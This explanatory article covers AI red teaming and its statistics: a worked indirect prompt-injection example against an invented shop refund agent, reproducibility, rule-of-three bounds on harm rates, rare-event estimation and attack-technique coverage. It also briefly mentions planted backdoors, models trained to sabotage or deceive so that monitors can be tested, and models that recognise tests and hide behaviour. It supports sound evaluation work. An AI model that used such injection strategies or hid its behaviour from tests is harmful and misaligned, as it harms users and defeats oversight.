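# Red teaming of AI systems as a rigorous, repeatable test, and its limits

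## What red teaming is, and what it would mean to repeat it

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. Armies and computer-security staff did it for decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions, write code and increasingly act on a user's behalf. The companies that build them now red-team them before release, and governments and auditors take an interest in the results. The result is often a number, such as the share of attacks that worked, which people compare between models and over time. Whether those comparisons are sound depends largely on whether someone who repeated the test would get the same result, and repeating it can mean several things.

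### From war games to language models

The name comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

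In computer security, red teaming is fairly well defined. The red team tries to get into a particular network or building and either succeeds or fails. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and concluded that AI red teaming is "fuzzier", because nobody has settled what it means to "break" a model.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises and share their methods. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually full record of one such exercise. The AI developer Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to hold conversations with its models and try to make them behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers chose not to define "harmful" because they considered the term too subjective. Each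 worker picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn and rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. By then, other researchers had begun to use language models as the attackers.

The term "red teaming" spread faster than agreement on what it meant. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this definition leaves open how to organise the effort, which flaws it should catch and how to report them. They reviewed six published exercises and 104 research papers and found that the term covered very different work. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, while crowdworkers and visitors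 to a live event spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

The term "red teaming" is broad partly because it already covered several activities before AI. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) notes that older red teams argued the opposing case, acted out simulations and probed for weaknesses. In AI, the word "attack" covers even more, from a criminal's attempt to break in to any test under unusual conditions, though one security practitioner told the researchers that colleagues do not accept fairness tests as red teaming. Automation has broadened the term further. Language models now write attacks and decide whether they worked, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that this blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking, the scoring of systems on a fixed set of tasks. The 23 tools for AI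 red teaming and related evaluation that CSET surveyed ranged from ready-made scans that send a stored list of prompts to frameworks in which testers write their own attacks and scoring. A company that says it "red-teamed" its model could mean that it used either kind of tool, or that specialists worked on it for half a year.

### One exercise, step by step

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. This example is invented, but CSET describes a real exercise on a similar system, an office assistant that could read and send email and access company data.

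The testers start from a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access and knowledge they have, and how much effort they will make. For the shop, they choose a stranger with an ordinary email account and no inside knowledge, who wants money or other customers' details and will send up to 200 emails. This threat model excludes a dishonest employee and an agent that wipes the order records by mistake.

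The testers then make their attempts, writing an email, reading what the agent does, and revising. Some of the emails have instructions to the agent hidden in an attachment. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions concealed in material an AI agent reads make it act against its user, in this case the shop. It differs from a jailbreak, which is an input that a user uses to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A campaign is a complete run of the procedure, in which later attempts build on earlier ones.

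Each attempt needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Judging is easy in the shop example, because a program can check the accounts for refunds that nobody was owed, but text is harder to judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a human reader may decide that it is harmless.

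The testers can now compute an attack success rate, the share of attack goals or attempts judged successful. Suppose 6 of the 200 emails worked, and the testers achieved two of their five goals. The rate is 3% of attempts or 40% of goals, so a report that gives only one figure has to state which it is.

Knowing that the agent obeys text in attachments is more useful to the shop than knowing the rate. The developers add a filter, and the testers come back to check whether it works. Majumdar and colleagues write that unless an organisation tracks what its red team found, fixes it and checks the fix, the work becomes "merely a performative exercise".

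### Four ways to repeat it

The shop's managers now ask whether the test is repeatable. The testers could answer by repeating four different things, with results like these:

| What the testers repeat | What they keep the same | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | The email, the agent and its settings | The agent pays out 19 times in 20 |
| A whole campaign | The team, its tools and the agent | Two campaigns in five find the refund flaw |
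| The protocol, with another team | The written protocol and the agent | The new team finds the flaw, but reports a success rate of 9% instead of 3% |
| The test, on a changed version | The stored email | The repaired agent refuses 20 times in 20, yet a new campaign gets a refund with a different email |

Replaying the email makes the test look dependable. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single success might have been a fluke, but 19 payouts in 20 replays rule that out. Ganguli and colleagues used this randomness by showing each worker two replies per turn, which gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad one. A replay shows that the flaw exists, but not how likely the testers were to find it.

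For that they have to rerun the campaign, and the same test then looks much weaker. An early reply sends the testers down one path or another, and three times in five the path leads away from the refund flaw. In the strict sense, repeatability means that the same team gets consistent results with the same tools on the same target. Human teams can hardly test for it, because they remember what worked last time, whereas an automated attacker can start afresh. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated runs against an ordinary computer system with known weaknesses. One AI model achieved full exploitation in 85% of its runs. Another did so in 56%, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Even this kind of repeatability is not always desirable, because someone looking for unknown weaknesses might well prefer the erratic attacker, though the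 steadier one is the better choice for confirming a known weakness.

Reproducibility is a stricter standard, because it requires a different team following the same written protocol to get consistent results. Small omissions in the protocol can prevent this. For example, the shop's second team might count store credit as a refund, or might have read an instruction that steered it towards attachments. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of the instructions alone. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five models, 22,500 in all, using the same attack method and judge throughout. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions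 included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not.

The examples and definitions came with particular source texts, and there were only five of these, so some other feature of the texts may explain the gaps. The researchers did vary the level of detail directly, and the overall rate ranged only from 16.1% to 18.3%. The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered more. Switching from one kind to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for switching target models. All the attackers were machines, and human teams may respond to instructions differently. Still, a protocol that omits the exact instructions leaves out part of the method, and Feffer and colleagues go further and call a success rate published without them "uninterpretable".

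Most developers need to retest changed versions because they update their models often. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that an updated system may no longer have the risks that testers found in the old one, and recommends turning findings into evaluations where possible. A regression test reruns attacks that once worked to see whether they still work on the new version. The shop's agent passes this test because the filter recognises the old email, but it remains open to attack because a live attacker would write a new one.

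Chouldechova and colleagues argue that applying the same procedure twice is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. In their example, a developer adds a benchmark's questions to the model's training data between two runs, so the second score no longer measures what the first one did, even though the procedure is identical. A valid comparison can also require different procedures. A fair test of toxic speech for a Canadian system has to use different prompts in English and French, though it needs one definition of toxic speech for both.

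### What rigour adds

A rigorous red-team test must be more than repeatable, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also gives repeatable readings. It first needs a stated claim to test. That claim should be about the agent, such as "A stranger with no inside knowledge, sending up to 200 emails, will obtain an undeserved refund or a customer's details in fewer than one attempt in 100," rather than just "We red-teamed the agent." The shop's first campaign succeeded in 3% of attempts, which is evidence against the claim. Published papers often leave this part vague. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging.

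The test also needs a known error rate, and it can err in two ways. First, the judge can be wrong about an attempt. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, drawn equally from two models, and got success rates for a single model ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their own human labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Second, the campaign can miss a flaw that is there. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running the campaign on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. CSET similarly suggests that tests of a model's safeguards always include a version with the safeguards removed, for comparison. The shop's unrepaired agent is an accidental positive control. Two campaigns in five found its refund flaw. On that very rough estimate, a single campaign would miss the flaw more often than not, so a clean result (a test that found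 no failures) would deserve little trust.

Some possible result also has to count against the claim. This is hard to arrange because a developer can present almost any outcome as good news, by saying either that the red team found nothing or that it found problems and the developer dealt with them. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024 found problematic behaviour, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model. That may have been the right decision each time, since the developers proposed or made changes in response. But an outsider cannot tell what result would have led to a different decision. The same researchers' questions for future exercises include what level of risk is acceptable, to be answered before testing starts, and whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the activity.

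### Measurement, performance or engineering

The broadest official assessment of red teaming is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. According to the report, the main advantage of red teaming over benchmarks is that the red team can adapt to the particular system, but a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. The report adds that research has "called into question whether red-teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results", and lists what can change the outcome: who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had raised the same doubt. The advantage and the doubt have the same cause, since a team that adapts as it goes will not do the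 same thing twice. The 2026 edition cites only one work for the doubt and gives no figure for how much results vary.

This assessment fits fairly well with a moderate position, which has opponents on both sides. The position is that red teaming reliably finds patterns of risk and supports continuous evaluation, but cannot guarantee safety, cover every attack or replace human judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes close to this view. It describes red teaming as "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities" but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss them.

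Some people regard red teaming as performance more than measurement. The label that stuck is "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues used it in 2024 to criticise a narrower problem, the habit of offering red teaming as the answer to every possible risk. They also reported that in all six of their cases red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, treating red teaming as a way for companies to show that they are already acting on concerns, with results that depend heavily on who does the testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that many campaigns are run in private and leave only a terse summary, so outsiders have almost no chance of reproducing them. The company may be able to repeat such a test perfectly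 well, but everyone else has to take the result on trust.

Singh and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that military red teams are useful because they stand outside standard procedure, and that standardising them would make them worse at catching an organisation's mistakes. If they are right, a perfectly repeatable red team would lose much of its value.

The opposing view is that enough automation turns red teaming into an ordinary engineering test, run on every new version like any other software check. Majumdar and colleagues partly support this view. They write that much of what is now called red teaming could be structured and automated, although they think real red teaming goes beyond technical methods. The paper on the 400-run experiment also supports it, since it recommends choosing automated attackers by measured consistency instead of anecdotes from single runs.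 One objection is that people still make the important choices. In the 22,500 automated attacks, success varied with instructions that people had first drafted. CSET found that more than half of the tools it surveyed used AI judges, and that the tools' documentation did not discuss how reliable those judges' scores were.

The disagreement is partly about what red teaming is for, which no experiment will settle, but evidence can bear on the rest. If red teaming is mostly performance, the results of repeated campaigns against an unchanged system should vary widely, with little stable pattern. If it is an engineering test, the results should vary less as testers add runs, and real-world attackers should seldom find a serious flaw that those runs missed.

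## What probability theory says about a test that finds no failures

If an email gets an undeserved refund out of the furniture shop's agent, and does so again when the testers resend it, the agent has a flaw, however many other emails it correctly refuses. A clean result proves much less, because after 200 refusals the 201st email may still work. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about ordinary software in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, where he called testing a good way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

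*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out two exceptions to it. A tester can try every input to a function that accepts only a few, and a pass rules out a bug for the input tested. Neither exception helps much with a language model, because nobody can try every possible email, and a model that chooses its words partly at random can fail on an email it passed before. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using any jailbreak. When the researchers took a single answer to each request, built from the likeliest word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

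A test that finds no failures can still put an upper limit on the harm rate, the probability that one trial, under a stated procedure and judge, produces a harmful output.

### The rule of three

If a model's harm rate is p, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the probabilities multiply, and the model passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this formula to tests such as AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass all 520 trials 0.5% of the time. With a harm rate of 0.1% it would pass them all 59% of the time, and with 0.01%, 95% of the time.

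Testers can also work backwards from a clean result to the highest harm rate that could plausibly have produced it. By convention, they rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when colleagues reported a series of operations without a complication. Drug-safety staff also use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

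If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.57%, or one in 174. An agent with a harm rate just under that bound would still fail more than 5,000 times in a million emails. A test needs about 2,995 prompts to keep the chance of missing a 0.1% harm rate below 5%, and the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

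The 95% means that a model with any harm rate above 0.57% would have failed such a test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the model's harm rate is below 0.57%. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment of how likely different harm rates seemed before the test, and after a clean result the answer depends heavily on that judgment. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a case in which 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. But someone who already expected the new agent to resemble the old one could put the limit at 0.11%.

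Supposedly neutral starting views do not solve the problem. With only ten patients, Winkler and colleagues got limits from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of the usual neutral views they started from. A developer who thinks a clean result on 500 prompts is enough because the previous model was safe is reasoning like the doctor who trusts the new contrast agent. The developer may be right, but most of the confidence then comes from the new model's resemblance to the previous one, and a red team's report should not attribute that confidence to the test.

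### How far a clean result should change a view

Kaur instead asks how much a clean result should move someone who is undecided between two hypotheses. Suppose a model has a harm rate of either 0.1% or 0.05%. (Kaur uses a halving because safety reports claim that improvement most often.) A model with the higher rate passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who thought the higher rate was 50% likely should now think it is about 44% likely, so they have learned very little from the test.

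The same test distinguishes between candidate rates far better when the harm is more common. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the worse model passes 0.5% of the time and the better one about 7%. The likelihood ratio is 0.07, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was the worse one should lower that to about 7% after it passes. When harm rates are small and one is half the other, the ratio is roughly e^(−np/2), where p is the higher rate. A result with no failures is therefore informative only if the worse model would probably have failed several times.

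Kaur uses this to calculate how many prompts a developer needs for a given claim. The harm rate at the top of each column is the worse model's, and the better model's rate is half that.

| What a clean result should do | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of missing this harm rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
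| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs to cut those odds to a hundredth. AdvBench is too small for that even at a 1% harm rate, though it is big enough to cut the odds to a tenth.

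The columns on the right soon require more prompts than a developer could run. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000, however varied the prompts are. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, since hardly anyone has measured the rates. Kaur concludes only that if a harm is that rare, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. For common harms, Kaur defends safety benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless.

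Part of that defence is the surprising result that a clean sheet can be stronger evidence than a failure. "A failure" here means exactly one failure in the whole run. The worse model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, so the failure doubles the odds that the model is the worse one, but the 519 passes pull the odds back down. The balance depends on the harm rate, as these results for 520 prompts show:

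| Harm rate of the worse model | Failures expected from it | Effect of a clean result | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 13.7 times towards the better model | 6.8 times towards the better model |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 3.7 times towards the better model | 1.8 times towards the better model |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.3 times towards the better model | 1.5 times towards the worse model |
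| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1.03 times towards the better model | 1.9 times towards the worse model |

At harm rates above 0.133%, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. Above about 0.27%, a single failure counts in the model's favor, because the worse model would probably have failed more often. A single failure counts against the model but weighs less than a test with no failures only between those two rates. With more prompts, the 0.133% threshold falls in proportion, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

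None of this weakens Dijkstra's point either, because the comparison is about how often the model fails, not whether it can produce a certain output at all. One reproduced failure nearly settles whether it can, provided the judge was right, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. For working instructions for a weapon, whether the model can produce them at all may well be the question that matters.

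### What a campaign is worth

The arithmetic so far treats each prompt as a trial. That suits a static test, which reuses a fixed list of attacks, but in a campaign like the shop's, each email depends on the replies to earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, has run one trial. To run a second, the evaluator must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks an evaluator is most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each probe as a separate trial.

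If the shop's testers send 200 emails in one campaign and find no failures, they can rule out only that such campaigns succeed more than 95% of the time, because the campaign counts as one trial. Counting each email as a trial would make the rule of three seem to limit the harm rate to 1.5%.

A single red-teaming campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system than against an acceptable one. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A campaign that finds no failures then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, because that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable system. A fixed benchmark testing for a 0.1% harm rate would need roughly 4,400 prompts to do as much.

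Now suppose the rates are 0.9 and 0.85. The campaign finds no failures 10% of the time against an unsafe system and 15% of the time against an acceptable one, so a clean result lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by only a third. Five clean campaigns lower them 7.6-fold, still less than one did when the rates were 0.9 and 0.1. Successful attacks are also very weak evidence, since each raises the odds of an unsafe system by only about 6%. The rates could be this close if the judge calls too many answers harmful, or if the attackers target trivial behavior that nearly every system will show.

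Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the point, but they show a problem with the attack success rate as testers usually report it. Both procedures succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell which one is worth paying for.

Estimating the 0.9 requires a positive control, such as the shop's unrepaired agent. Two of five campaigns found the refund flaw in that agent, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If we generously assume that a campaign never raises a false alarm against a sound agent, each clean campaign against the repaired agent multiplies the odds that the flaw is still there by 0.6. The shop then needs six clean campaigns in a row to cut those odds to less than a twentieth of their starting value. This calculation treats the 40% rate as known, but two successes in five tries are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about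 5% to 85%.

Doctors face the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. Some AI researchers now build positive controls. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that outsiders could audit a company's safety methods using models with a planted "backdoor", harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic trains models to sabotage or deceive and checks whether its monitoring catches them. But Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish how often their tests detect the known flaw, and without that figure nobody can judge how much evidence a clean result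 provides.

A positive control can mislead too. A flaw researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a model that recognises tests may hide what the control would reveal. The success rate against acceptable systems is even harder to estimate, because testers need a system they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests deliberately guessing high, which makes a clean result look like weaker evidence than it may be.

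### Similar prompts and unfamiliar ones

The prompts in a fixed list are not fully independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get an effective sample size. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family (the prompts made from one template), and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement.

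If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with ρ at 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25, they would be equivalent to only 153, and the limit would be about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends basing published figures on a statistical model of the clustering.

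*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of grouped questions on ordinary tests of ability. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP's questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%. Because the effect varies so much, testers have to measure the clustering in their own data rather than guess it.

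Sampling several answers to the same prompt raises the same issue. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of them were harmful. About half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

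Even if the prompts are independent, a test that finds no failures limits the harm rate only for prompts of the same kind. Suppose the shop's agent pays out whenever a customer writes in Portuguese, and all the test emails are in English. The test will miss this failure however many English emails the testers add. The limit applies to other kinds of prompts only if something links them to the ones tested.

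Kaur tried to measure how far apart the two sets are by comparing AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, whether Kaur compared the words or the meaning. But the real queries came from ordinary users. People who attack a system on purpose may write prompts much more like the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

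Small differences in wording can affect the harm rate as much as the topic does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated harm rate often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who used the original wording would have found the model safe.

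### Rare failures on a limited budget

Kaur's pessimism about rare harms depends on two more assumptions, about how rare the harms are and how many trials a developer can run. Published harm rates are scarce, and Kaur concedes that better ones would change the exact percentages. The 10,000-sample experiment on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that low rates are common, at least in small models. For most of the 313 requests, the model's most likely answer was not harmful, but at least one of the 10,000 sampled answers was.

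The assumption about the budget looks weaker, because some ways of estimating a small probability take fewer samples than waiting for the event. Angell and colleagues used one called importance sampling. They first made a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers, by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with such answers. They then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer that the original is a thousand times less likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaging these weights over all the samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's harm rate.

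With 500 samples, the method could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000. Five hundred clean answers from the original model would only have shown that the rate was below 0.6%. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They estimated probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the retraining included. The models were small, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and the events in the tests with the 800-fold gain were appearances of particular words or word fragments, chosen because the researchers could check their true probability. The estimates were also rough, and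 on the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, those for the rarest events could be off by a factor of about 16.

Another approach needs no unsafe copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, paused the model partway through its answers, dropped some that seemed unlikely to become harmful, and continued several copies of those that seemed more likely to. They adjusted each answer's statistical weight to account for the dropping and copying, so the estimate stayed correct on average.

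None of this contradicts Kaur's calculation, which covers only plain, independent trials. Kaur says that a method that finds rare harms more efficiently would move the boundary, and these methods probably have moved it for developers. They help outside auditors less, because all three need access to the model's internals. They also start from a fixed prompt, so they can show how often the shop's agent would fall for one particular email, but not how often it would fall for a different one.

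In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) accounted for variation between prompts by measuring the probability that each one would produce the harmful behaviour, rather than marking it as a pass or a failure. Two prompts can both pass even if one has a failure probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion, and a record of passes doesn't show that difference. The researchers used the ten highest probabilities and a result from the statistics of extremes to project the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

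That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size. But Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, and that attackers did not adapt. Their method helps with the size of the test but does not solve the problem of the Portuguese emails.

### What developers would have to report

A single table entry can report a clean result properly if it gives the count, the upper limit on the true rate and the main assumption. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genome designs, reports in one entry that the system wrongly refused none of 288 legitimate research requests and that the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 1.03%, "conditional on independence".

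Kaur proposes a fuller template with 22 entries for each type of harm. A developer would state:

- the threat model, the procedure, and whether a trial is a prompt or a campaign
- the exact numbers of trials and failures, and how many responses it sampled per prompt
- how strongly related prompts agree, and the limit on the harm rate with and without a correction for this
- how often the procedure succeeds against a positive control and against an acceptable system
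- how closely the test prompts resemble those in real use
- the strongest claim that the result supports

Developers seem not to have everything the template asks for yet, although Kaur writes that they do. They could easily publish the counts and the number of responses per prompt. But the two success rates require separate experiments, one of which Kaur calls harder than the other, and a developer cannot compare its prompts with real attacks until someone collects enough of those attacks.

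In a preliminary review of nine public reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one measure for which a developer gave even the easy figures, the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials. The developers did not state in any of the nine reports how strongly the results of related prompts agreed. The newest report is from May 2025, so the review cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

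## Estimating how many failures a red team did not find

Most red teams find some failures, and the developer then needs to know how many they missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they trap, and software testers have borrowed their methods. These methods assume that people search more or less at random, but red teams deliberately search where they expect to find failures.

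### Why nobody can try everything

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker can write 100,000^50, or 10^250, different messages of 50 tokens (about two sentences), and each extra token multiplies that number by 100,000. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, use the 10^250 figure to show that no red team, human or automated, can search the whole space.

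Testers of the furniture shop's agent also have to consider more than single messages. A customer can write in any language, attach a file, and write again after reading the reply. The agent's actions also depend on the records it looks up. If it has ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five tool calls.

Nearly all of the 10^250 messages are gibberish, so their number alone does not make testing hopeless. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful attacks use a fairly small number of strategies, such as claiming authority or disguising an instruction as a system message. They conjecture that these attacks form separate clusters, so testers would need to try every cluster but not every message. When they grouped attacks automatically by how the text was built, the agreement with their own categories was about halfway between chance and perfect.

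Testers need a list of clusters to cover them all, and researchers have not agreed on one. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of attack categories. They also compared 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes. Some sort attacks by the attacker's goal, others by the route the text takes or the stage of the attack. A team that has tried everything on one list may therefore have missed whole sections of another.

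### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of attack or failure that a test has exercised or found. Testers can count at least four different things:

| What they count | At the furniture shop | What full coverage would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every email a customer could send | Failures that occur only on some attempts |
| Attack techniques | Claiming authority, switching language and so on | Techniques that nobody has listed |
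| Kinds of harm | Undeserved refunds, leaked addresses, deleted orders | Other ways of causing the same harm |
| Parts of the system | The inbox, attachments, order records and refund tool | Other ways of attacking the same part |

These also multiply, so with 34 techniques, three kinds of harm and four parts of the system, the shop's testers would have 408 combinations to try in each language.

A high figure for one kind of coverage can hide a low figure for another. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that looks for prompt injections in simulated workplaces such as a bank and a travel agency. The attacker found a working attack through all 27 places where an outsider could plant text, and through 60 of the 61 tools that the agents use to read such text. But it got the agents to misuse only 52 of their 90 action tools, which send money or change files.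 The paper's introduction reports 98.4% tool coverage, but that figure counts only the reading tools. He, Mitra and colleagues think the other 38 action tools were harder to reach because they need long chains of earlier steps, and the researchers do not treat a failed attack as proof of security.

Attackers can also rank differently by coverage than by attack success rate. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tests a tool that, for each scenario, writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques and reworks the ones that fail, stopping when one succeeds. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's successful attacks used 31 of the 34 techniques on the paper's list, while none of three rival attackers used more than 22. One rival broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but used only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Developers who tested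 only with that rival would learn little about the other 13 techniques.

AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because the same list is used to guide its attacks and to score them. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead narrowed to 22.9 techniques, against 20.4 for the best rival. The list also grows as people invent new attacks, so 31 out of 34 is a share of only the techniques known in 2026.

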